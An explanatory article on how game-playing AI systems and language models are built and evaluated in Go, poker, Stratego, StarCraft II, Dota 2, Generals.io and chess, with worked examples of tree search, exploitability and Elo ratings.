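# Game benchmarks as evidence of AI strategic reasoning under uncertainty and deception

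## Strategy games, the systems that play them, and how skill is measured

Researchers in artificial intelligence use strategy games as benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing programs with one another and with people. Games suit this purpose because their rules are explicit, the result of a match doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and popular games have human champions to measure programs against. The computer Deep Blue beat the human world champion at chess in 1997, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes as a landmark for the field. A program beat a human champion at Go in 2016.

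Much of the effort since then has gone into games where players cannot see everything. The usual reason given is that most real contests also involve hidden information. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give financial markets, military conflict and negotiations as examples. If they are right, a program that out-bluffs the best poker players may have an ability that matters well beyond poker, or it may just be very good at poker. It is hard to tell which without knowing what the games demand, how the programs play them and what their scores mean.

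Two kinds of program play these games. A specialised game system is built or trained to play a single game or a family of games. A language model is a general model, trained mainly on text, that reads a description of the game and writes down its move. Specialised engines were still far ahead at chess when Google launched Game Arena, a public platform on which language models play each other. Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* (2025) that these engines "would beat every frontier model without a doubt".

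### What the games demand

In a game of perfect information, every player sees the whole state of the game. The definition in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also requires that only one player moves at a time and that everyone knows the full history of moves. Go meets this definition. Poker does not, because the cards are private, and neither does rock-paper-scissors, because each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Games that don't meet the definition have hidden information, also called imperfect information. In video games, it often takes the form of fog of war, which limits a player's view to the part of the map near their own units.

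The amount of hidden information varies enormously between games. In Texas hold'em there are 1,326 possible two-card hands. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that the positions consistent with what a player has seen often number around a million and can reach a billion. Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces.

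Games also differ in tempo. Go players take turns, and a game lasts about 150 moves. Dota 2 runs in real time, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. The program described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) made about 20,000 decisions per match. In real-time games, fast reactions and precise control also help players win, though neither is strategy.

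Games also differ in the number of sides. Two-sided games are normally zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Team games add the problem of coordinating with partners. Games with three or more independent players allow alliances and betrayals, and the theory that works for two players gives much weaker guarantees for these games.

Most of these games involve no talk, so players can deceive only through their moves. Werewolf, a social deduction game in which a secret minority tries to avoid being identified, is played entirely in conversation. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of Werewolf to Google's platform alongside poker.

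Five games carry most of the history.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. A player removes a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has around 250 legal moves on a typical turn.

In two-player ("heads-up") no-limit Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with five face-up cards revealed in stages. The players bet between stages, and "no-limit" means that a player can bet as much as all their chips. A player takes the pot by showing the better hand or by getting the other to fold, so a weak hand can win.

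Stratego is a board wargame in which each side sets out 40 pieces in secret and the players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces and remove at least one from the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag.

StarCraft II players pick one of three races, build an economy and an army, and direct hundreds of units at once under fog of war. A game takes about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) puts the number of possible choices at each step at roughly 10^26.

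In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. Heroes collect gold and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings. It wins by destroying a structure called the ancient in the enemy base.

A sixth game, Generals.io, matters for recent results. In this browser game, two armies grow and spread across a partly hidden grid, each trying to capture the other's general.

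### How a specialised game system learns

AlphaZero, the program of Silver and colleagues, has the standard parts in their simplest arrangement. A neural network with parameters θ takes a position *s* and returns a policy **p**, which gives each move a probability, and a value *v*, which estimates the result from that position:

(**p**, *v*) = f_θ(*s*)

The network starts out random and improves through self-play, which means that the program plays against itself. Before each move it searches: it runs many simulated continuations, favouring moves that it has tried seldom, that the policy rates as likely, and that have led to positions of high value. The outcome is a second, better set of move probabilities **π**. The program picks its move from **π**, does the same for the other side, and goes on until the game ends with a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts θ to reduce

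(*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second pulls the raw policy towards the probabilities that search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. Most of the improvement comes from the second term, because search selects moves better than the raw policy does, the policy learns to imitate the search, and the next search then starts from a stronger policy. The process uses no human games.

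Self-play can also go in circles, with version A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A program that always trains against its latest version may then keep relearning what it has forgotten. Vinyals and colleagues addressed this in StarCraft II by training against a league of past and rival versions, starting from records of human games. Berner and colleagues played a fifth of their Dota 2 training games against older versions. Yet in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) succeeded while training only against the current version and rewarding only wins and losses.

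Search during play is optional. The StarCraft II and Dota 2 systems chose their moves directly from the policy, as did DeepNash, the Stratego program described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). By contrast, Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess, relies on search and evaluates positions using Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess.

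Hidden information makes search much harder because there is no single known position to search from. The right move with one hand also depends on what the player would have done with other hands. For example, a large bet on strong cards earns more if the player sometimes makes the same bet on weak ones. Libratus, which outplayed champion poker players in 2017 according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), belongs to a line of programs that reason through everything the players might hold. That is feasible with the 1,326 possible hands in poker, but not with the 10^33 possible set-ups in Stratego. Ataraxos, the Stratego program of Sokota and colleagues, instead uses a belief model, a network trained to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. The program samples plausible arrangements, plays candidate moves forward in each, and shifts its policy towards the moves that turned out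 well.

### How a language model plays

To play a game, a language model needs software called a harness. The harness typically gives the model the rules, the current state, the earlier moves and the required answer format, then extracts a move from the model's reply and passes it to the game. Designers have to decide what happens when a move is illegal, whether the model keeps notes, and whether it may use tools. In the first Game Arena chess ranking, according to the organisers quoted by Chessdom, the models had only text input, with no tools and no checking of moves.

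Such decisions can change the result a good deal. *AutoHarness* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind researchers, describes a way to have a model write its own harness as code. The work was motivated by illegal moves, which accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Game Arena chess competition, according to a summary of the paper. In the most flexible version of the method, the code picks the moves and the language model takes no part in the match. The model has then in effect written a specialised game system, and it is not obvious whether a win would measure the model's skill or that system's.

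A model's score depends on more than whether its moves are legal. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play three-player matches of ten modern board games. Qwen3.8-Max finished ahead of 70% of its opponents under one harness and 58% under another. The researchers therefore treat the model and harness together as the player, which seems the right way to read any such score.

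### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to define what it means to play a hidden-information game well. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Any fixed choice loses to something, so a careful player uses a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. Suppose both players choose each option a third of the time. Each then expects 0, and neither can do better by changing only their own play. A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. Formally, with *u_i* for player *i*'s payoff, π_i* for that player's strategy and π_−i* for everyone else's,

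*u_i*(π_i*, π_−i*) ≥ *u_i*(π_i, π_−i*) for every alternative π_i and every player *i*.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this safety. It is the amount that a perfectly adapted opponent could win against the strategy. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who notices will always play paper. The opponent then wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so the exploitability is the average gain of 1/4 per game. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and the equal mixture has an exploitability of 0.

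An unexploitable strategy may not win much. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock, while always choosing paper would win every game. Equilibrium strategies are also safe only when there are two players with opposed interests. With three or more players, the others' choices can leave a player worse off even if that player sticks to an equilibrium strategy.

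In a game as large as Stratego, nobody can compute the perfect reply to a system's strategy, so researchers test exploitability by having strong humans, or programs trained for the purpose, look for weaknesses in a fixed system. The amount these opponents reliably win is a lower limit on the system's exploitability. If they find no weaknesses, that is only weak evidence that none exist.

### Elo ratings

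The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, devised for chess. If two players have ratings *E_i* and *E_j*, the expected score of player *i* is

*p_ij* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E_j* − *E_i*)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw 1/2. Take a lead of 430 points. The exponent is −430/400 = −1.075, and 10^−1.075 is about 0.084, so the expected score is 1/1.084, or about 92%. That could mean 92 wins and 8 losses in a hundred games, or 84 wins and 16 draws.

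The formula can also convert a match score into a rating difference. Obscuro won 16 games and lost 4 against the top-rated human at Fog of War chess, a score of 80%, which Zhang and Sandholm convert to a lead of 241 points. Twenty games give only a rough estimate. Assuming the games are independent, a standard 95% interval for the score runs from about 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 45 to 490 points.

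Players with the same Elo rating can be at opposite extremes of exploitability. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors league has four players. One always plays rock, one always plays paper, one always plays scissors, and one chooses among the three at random with equal probability. Each scores 50% against the rest, so all four get the same rating, but the first three would lose every game to an opponent who knew their habit. A high rating is evidence that a player beats the opponents in its pool when they play as they normally do.

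### What "superhuman" covers

A system is superhuman if it is stronger than the best human players under stated match conditions, and those conditions matter as much as the score. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system of Berner and colleagues, beat the world champions in a version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes. It also received all the visible information at once, whereas a human has to click around the map. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system, played from anonymous accounts with a limited rate of actions. Vinyals and colleagues note that this evaluation does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against opponents who played it repeatedly.

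Conditions can favour the human as well. Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, played Ataraxos in 20 games over three weeks. He received a bonus for each win or draw and knew that the program would not adapt to him. A lopsided result under those conditions is stronger evidence than the same score from a single afternoon. Obscuro's match was played at three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. That is the normal pace for Fog of War chess, which people seldom play slowly, but the match does not show how the best humans would do with an hour to think.

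The table gives the best human comparison for each landmark system, dated by when the games took place.

| Game | System | Year | Hidden information | Best human comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue | 1997 | No | Beat the world champion | Silver and colleagues |
| Go | AlphaGo | 2016 | No | Beat a world champion | Berner and colleagues |
| No-limit hold'em, two players | Libratus | 2017 | Yes | Outplayed champion players | *AI Finds A Way* |
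| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | 2019 | Yes | Beat the world champions, team OG, 2–0 | Berner and colleagues |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | 2019 | Yes | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | Vinyals and colleagues |
| Stratego | DeepNash | 2022 | Yes | Top three on the Gravon platform, winning 84% of games | *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* |
| Fog of War chess | Obscuro | 2024 | Yes | Beat the top-rated player 16–4 | Zhang and Sandholm |
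| Stratego | Ataraxos | 2025 | Yes | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Niemeijer | Sokota and colleagues |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' agent | 2026 | Yes | Beat the two strongest players 189–67 and 32–18 | Straka and colleagues |

AlphaStar and DeepNash differ from the other systems. Both reached the level of expert humans, but neither result is a win over the world's best player.

Every row is a specialised game system. Language models mostly have ratings from playing one another, and those ratings have no fixed relation to human skill. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, and whoever runs the ranking chooses where the scale sits. Zhang, Li and colleagues set the average of their group at 1,500, while Vinyals and colleagues, tracking AlphaStar's training, gave zero to a bot that comes with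 the game. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took first place in Game Arena's Four in a Row in March 2026 with 676 points, 199 ahead of the previous leader. With a 199-point lead, the new leader should score about 76% against the old one. But the 676 rating alone doesn't show whether the model plays better or worse than people, which could only be learned from games against people or against an opponent that people have also played.

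## Planning ahead: Go

Planning means choosing a move for its later consequences. A strong Go player can also choose well by habit, recognizing a familiar shape in a corner and knowing where the next stone usually goes without considering how the board will look ten moves later. An onlooker can rarely tell whether a move came from planning or habit, because both often lead to the same move. The difference is easier to detect in a program, because its designers can switch off the part that looks ahead and measure how well the rest plays.

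Go has too many possible sequences of moves for any player to check them all. With around 250 legal moves per turn, there are nearly 4 billion ways to play just the next four moves. AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, used two neural networks to reduce the number of sequences it had to examine. Its policy network, trained at first on the moves of human experts, picked out the few moves worth examining. Its value network estimated who was ahead in a position without following every line to the end of the game. As a second check, AlphaGo also played quick games to the end from the positions it examined.

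*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. The new program learned without human examples and used one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions. It no longer played quick simulated games to help with evaluation. AlphaZero then extended nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

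### One cycle of Monte Carlo tree search

These programs look ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. For every move *a* from a position *s*, the program stores three numbers: *P*(*s*, *a*), the probability that the policy gives the move; *N*(*s*, *a*), the number of times the search has tried it; and *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average value of the positions it has led to. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero repeated the following cycle 1,600 times for each move it played, which took about 0.4 seconds in all.

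1. **Select.** From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. It does the same at the next position, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expand and evaluate.** The network takes the new position and returns a policy and a value. The program adds the position to the tree, with the policy supplying *P* for each of its moves.
3. **Back up.** The program carries the new value back along the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its *Q* becomes the average including the new value.

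The term *U* is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ_b *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The sum counts all visits to moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Early in the search the visit counts are low, so the policy largely determines which moves the program explores. As a move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and its results matter more.

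Suppose there are three possible moves, *c* is 1, and the search has made 16 visits, so the square root is 4. For move A, *U* is 0.60 × 4 / 11, or about 0.22.

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The policy gives A a higher probability, but B has given better results, so the next cycle explores B. Suppose it reaches a position where the opponent has a strong reply, and the network values that position at −0.40 for the player choosing between A and B. B's average falls to (5 × 0.20 − 0.40) / 6 = 0.10. With 17 visits in total, A now scores 0.32 and B 0.28, so the search returns to A.

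When the cycles run out, a program set to play at full strength plays the move with the most visits. Here that would be A, with 10 of the 17. If B's continuations had kept turning out well, B would have overtaken A, and the program would have played B even though the policy favored A.

### Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al.) describes this as the first win by a program over a human professional in full-sized Go. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

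The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. It surprised both Lee and the commentators, according to *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. The move is a good example of planning rather than human habit. Imitating people would almost never have produced it, so it must have come from the search and the values the search collected.

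Lee won the fourth game, after AlphaGo replied badly to an unexpected move in the middle of the board. The selection formula suggests how this can happen. A move with a policy probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of only 0.004 after 1,600 visits to other moves (again with *c* = 1), so the search ignores it unless the alternatives look bad. The bonus grows with the total number of visits, so the search eventually tries the move, but perhaps not before the program has to play. If the neglected move is the opponent's best reply, the program will choose its own move without taking that reply into account.

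A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Later that year it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke's reaction: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Strong Go programs still lose to opponents who have searched for their specific weaknesses.

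### How much comes from search

Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. On the same scale, the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144 and the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739. By the Elo formula, the network alone should score about 37% against the Fan Hui version and 2% against the Lee version.

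Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network nearly matches a program that beat a European champion, and search adds 2,130 rating points. No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. If that scale is comparable to DeepMind's, which is not guaranteed, AlphaGo Zero needed search to surpass the best humans.

The split between the network and search understates the role of search in one respect. The network learned its policy from search during 29 million games against itself, so that policy is, in a sense, stored planning.

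In another respect the split overstates search's contribution, because how well search works depends on the network that guides it. When the researchers kept AlphaGo Zero's search but replaced its network with one of the older AlphaGo design, trained on the same games, the program lost about 1,200 Elo points. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero also beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips to its opponent's 48. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and the engine Stockfish about 70 million, yet Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 28 games of their match and drew the other 72.

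In chess, a network can reach grandmaster level without any search. A DeepMind network with 270 million parameters did this, reaching a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The median grandmaster there is rated 2,730, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026).

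Even with search switched off, a network may not play purely by habit, because it may still look ahead to some extent. Bhaskar and colleagues cite work by Jenner and colleagues, who found that the network of the chess engine Leela represents upcoming tactical sequences internally.

### What people learned from the programs

People plan differently from these programs, for example in ladders. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, sometimes across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. This is probably because a person sees the repeating pattern and can skip to the end, while the program has to work through a long sequence move by move.

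Since early 2017, players have been able to study with a free program similar to AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined how professional play changed and, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found much more innovation in the openings of human games from 2018 to 2021, as well as better moves. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that new moves and move quality increased together, so players were not just experimenting at random.

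The same review cites a study by Choi and colleagues that measured the effect. The quality of players' individual decisions had been fairly stable until the free program came out. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two percentage points above the old level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

A natural experiment gives stronger evidence than timing alone that the programs caused this. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

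It is less clear that people now plan better. Much of the reported change is in the opening, where a player can use a program's moves memorised before the game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* also reports that human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero more often than they used to, with a steep rise since 2017. Either copying or reading the board more deeply would produce that pattern. If it is mostly copying, professionals have learned the results of a program's search as habits, roughly as AlphaGo Zero's network did in training.

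### Planning without search

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, picked an action every 0.133 seconds without using search. Any planning had to come from training, which made actions more likely if they tended to lead to reward later.

How much later depends on the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. Training aims to maximise

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

where *r_n* is the reward *n* steps from now. A reward therefore loses a little of its weight with every step of delay. It has lost half when γⁿ = 1/2. Taking logarithms gives

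*n* = ln 2 / (−ln γ) ≈ 0.693 / (1 − γ)

since −ln γ is very close to 1 − γ when γ is close to 1. Multiplying by the length of a step, *T*, turns this half-life into seconds. Berner and colleagues instead use a horizon, *H* = *T* / (1 − γ), so the half-life is about 0.693 *H*. They raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds over the course of training. The table applies the formula to those two figures and to two other horizons that they used.

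| Horizon | γ | Half-life | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 42 seconds | 0.005% |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 2.1 minutes | 3.6% |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 4.2 minutes | 19% |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 9.7 minutes | 49% |

Even at the longest horizon, victory at the end of a 45-minute match has only about 4% of its full weight in the opening seconds. The system also received rewards for actions such as gathering resources and killing enemy heroes, which gave it nearer goals.

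A long horizon in the formula doesn't guarantee that a system learns to use it. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected games this long to need new methods, such as training a system to set itself subgoals (OpenAI, 2018). To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with various horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons won more often against the starting agent, up to the longest horizon tested (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains shrank. This is fairly direct evidence that consequences several minutes away influenced the agent's choices.

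In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans inside the network. They trained small additional networks to predict future events, such as which enemy buildings a hero would soon help destroy, from the memory that OpenAI Five carries from step to step. They found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against the world champions, these networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In another, the predicted attack disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend.

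These results fit the idea that the system formed and revised plans, but the same method also predicted when the *enemy* would destroy buildings, which can't have been OpenAI Five's own plan. The memory clearly held forecasts of the game. It is harder to establish whether some of those forecasts were also intentions that guided what the system did next. The horizon experiment seems to be better evidence of planning.

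### Language models at chess

Language models have no separate search procedure, though a model that reasons in text before it answers can write out possible sequences of moves and compare them. Kelly describes language models as playing chess by pattern recognition and "intuition" rather than brute-force calculation.

The records of their games partly support this. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had models available in February 2026 play 40 games against each rival. The models saw the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and they lost after failing four times in a row to give a legal move. Judged by Stockfish, they were about even in the opening, and gaps between them appeared in the middle of the game. Illegal moves also came mostly later on, and one common error was to leave the king in check. The researchers think memorised openings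 are part of the explanation. That is plausible, but the weaker models' problem may be more basic than poor planning, since a player who loses track of the pieces can't plan. The strongest models, from Google's Gemini 3 family, needed a retry in fewer than one game in five.

Game Arena's chess ratings compare the models only with one another. In an October 2026 paper, Bhaskar and colleagues compare language models with people. Each model, set to high reasoning effort, played 32 games against chess engines of known strength, and the researchers converted the results to the Lichess rating scale.

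| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Median international master | 2,560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1,822 |

By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro should score about 4.5% against the median grandmaster. With 32 games per model the ratings are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Still, models have improved a lot in a short time. In *LLM CHESS*, published in December 2025, only one tested model, OpenAI's o3, did better than the average Chess.com player.

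Bhaskar and colleagues also tested planning more directly. They asked the models for the best move and the line of play they expected to follow, and counted any move that cut the expected win rate by 10% or more as a mistake. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move avoided a mistake 89% of the time, but its whole line was free of mistakes only 63% of the time. When its first move was sound, the rest of the line therefore contained a mistake in about three of every ten cases. This suggests that the model relies a good deal on recognition to choose its first moves, though a player can still do well with sound first moves and faulty lines.

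One system in the same paper, QUEEN, has a rating of 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's. It is a small language model joined to Leela's chess network, so it belongs with the specialised game systems. At an early stage of training, replacing the chess network with a written description of the board lowered QUEEN's rating from 1,782 to 514, the same rating as a model that lost all 32 of its games.

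## Allocating resources in real time: StarCraft II and Generals.io

Unlike chess players, who start with a full army, players in a real-time strategy game must build their army with resources from an economy they are developing at the same time. Resource allocation means dividing these limited resources among growth, defence, attack and scouting while seeing only some of the opponent's choices. No division is right against every opponent. A player who puts nearly everything into growth should beat an opponent who grows more slowly, but may lose within minutes to one who has committed everything to an early attack. Scouting helps players tell which kind of opponent they face, but it also takes units and attention.

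### What a castle costs in Generals.io

Army units are the only resource in Generals.io, so its trade-offs are simple enough to calculate by hand. A neutral castle starts with 40 to 50 units inside, and a player must sacrifice about as many to capture it. The castle then produces one unit every two turns for its new owner. A player who sacrifices 45 units therefore recovers them after 90 turns, or 45 seconds at the game's pace of two turns a second.

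Until then, the owner is weaker than if they had kept the units. After *t* turns the shortfall is

45 − *t*/2

so it is 30 units after 30 turns and 15 after 60. Suppose both players have 100 units and equal income, and one of them takes a castle. The two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an army moves one step per turn. If the opponent has a single large army ready at home and marches at once, it can arrive after 17 turns, when the castle has produced only 8 units. The owner then has 63 units (plus ordinary income) against the attacker's 100 (plus the same income). An opponent who waits 90 turns finds no shortfall at all.

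The opponent may well notice the purchase, because although fog hides the castle, a public scoreboard shows each player's total land and army. If a player who isn't fighting anyone loses about 45 units and gains a single cell, they have almost certainly bought a castle. The scoreboard doesn't show the location of the castle or the rest of the army, so the opponent knows when to attack but may not know where.

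Players can also get units from land instead of castles. Every 50 turns, each plain cell produces one unit for its owner, so a castle produces as many units as 25 plain cells. Straka and colleagues point out that land taken just before one of these turns is especially valuable because it produces a unit almost at once. They also note that a player who expands too far spreads their army too thin to stop a concentrated attack.

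Whether a castle is worth buying also depends on how much of the game is left. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games to check their simulator, and those games lasted about 390 turns on average. At that length, a castle taken at turn 150 would produce about 120 units by the end, while one taken at turn 320 would produce 35, fewer than it cost. Players don't know in advance how long a game will last, and buying too many castles may make it end early.

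### How AlphaStar learned

StarCraft II poses the same problem with many more things to buy. Workers gather resources, which the player can spend on more workers, buildings, research or many kinds of fighting units. Each kind is strong against some and weak against others, so no single army is best.

This makes it hard for a program to learn by trial and error alone. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose, so training will push it back towards ground units. It would have to happen to take thousands of suitable actions in a row before aircraft helped it win.

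AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people. Its developers trained a network to predict players' next actions, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. In most cases the network also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made. Imitation alone produced a program rated above 84% of human players.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which AlphaStar played against other agents and training made actions more likely if they led to wins. A win counted the same however long it took. To keep the human strategies from disappearing, training also penalized AlphaStar whenever its choices drifted from those of the imitation stage and, in some training games, rewarded it for following a build order from a human game. In smaller test runs, agents reached an Elo rating of 1,540 with all the human data and 149 without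 any, on a scale where a bot that does nothing is rated 0.

The opponents came from a league with three kinds of agent. The main agents tried to beat everyone. They spent about a third of their games on ordinary self-play and half on past members of the league, favouring the ones they found hardest. If agent *A* beats opponent *B* with probability *x*, the chance of choosing *B* is proportional to

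*f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*

where a higher *p* concentrates the games more heavily on hard opponents. Take *p* = 2 and three opponents whom the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent would play 1% of its games against the easiest, 28% against the middle one and 71% against the hardest. Under this rule a rare strategy that beats the main agent can't hide in a good average.

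The main exploiters only had to beat the current main agents, not play well in general. An all-in early attack that any prepared opponent would stop is still useful if it beats a main agent that has spent too much on growth, because the main agent then has to learn to prepare for it. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, the league saved a copy and returned the exploiter to the imitation stage to look for another exploit. The league exploiters searched in a similar way for strategies that worked against the whole league.

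DeepMind ran three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters for 44 days, producing almost 900 saved players. In matches among these players, the researchers counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter but only about 200 among main agents alone, which suggests why the exploiters were needed. In the smaller test runs, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

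### Ratings and army choices

AlphaStar's finished agents, one for each of the game's three races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg), played on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, in 2019. For comparison, the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who advised the project, averaged a rating of 6,336 over 200 matches. The last column uses Battle.net's formula for the chance of winning, Φ((*r* − *r*′)/568), where *r* and *r*′ are the two ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

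| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Expected win rate against a player rated 6,336 |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

Each final rating is based on only 30 games. All three ratings fall in the Grandmaster league, the highest on Battle.net. The "above 99.8%" ranking is relative to about 90,000 active players on the European server, so up to 180 players ranked above AlphaStar.

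AlphaStar's choices changed during training much as human play has changed over the game's history. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) describes how agents in the league at first favoured risky early attacks. Later agents gave these up for longer-term investments, such as putting more workers than usual on a base. Some sacrificed two Oracles, a kind of flying raider, to disrupt the opponent's workers. The castle arithmetic also gives reason to expect this shift, since growth becomes worthwhile once a player can survive the early attacks.

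Professional players were impressed by AlphaStar but had reservations. In DeepMind's second article titled *AlphaStar* (October 2019), TLO praised the system's judgment of when to fight or withdraw. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said its unusual play made him wonder how much of the game professionals had explored. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said he could still spot weaknesses.

Players who reviewed its online games complained that it scouted little and rarely adapted its army to what the opponent was building. An earlier version had the same problem in an exhibition game against MaNa, who kept raiding its base with a flying transport. The program chased the transport with three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units. A single Phoenix, a cheap fighter, would have ended the raids. A beginner might make the same mistake, but would probably realize after the second raid that they were spending resources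 on the wrong unit.

### Strategy or speed

Before that exhibition, AlphaStar had become famous for two matches played in December 2018 and announced by DeepMind in January. It beat TLO 5–0 and then MaNa, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, also 5–0. The conditions were narrow, with both sides playing Protoss, which was not TLO's usual race, on a single map. AlphaStar could also see everything its units saw across the whole map at once, while a human has to move the camera to see more than one screenful.

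DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. A new version that had to move a camera reached almost the same rating as the original in internal tests.

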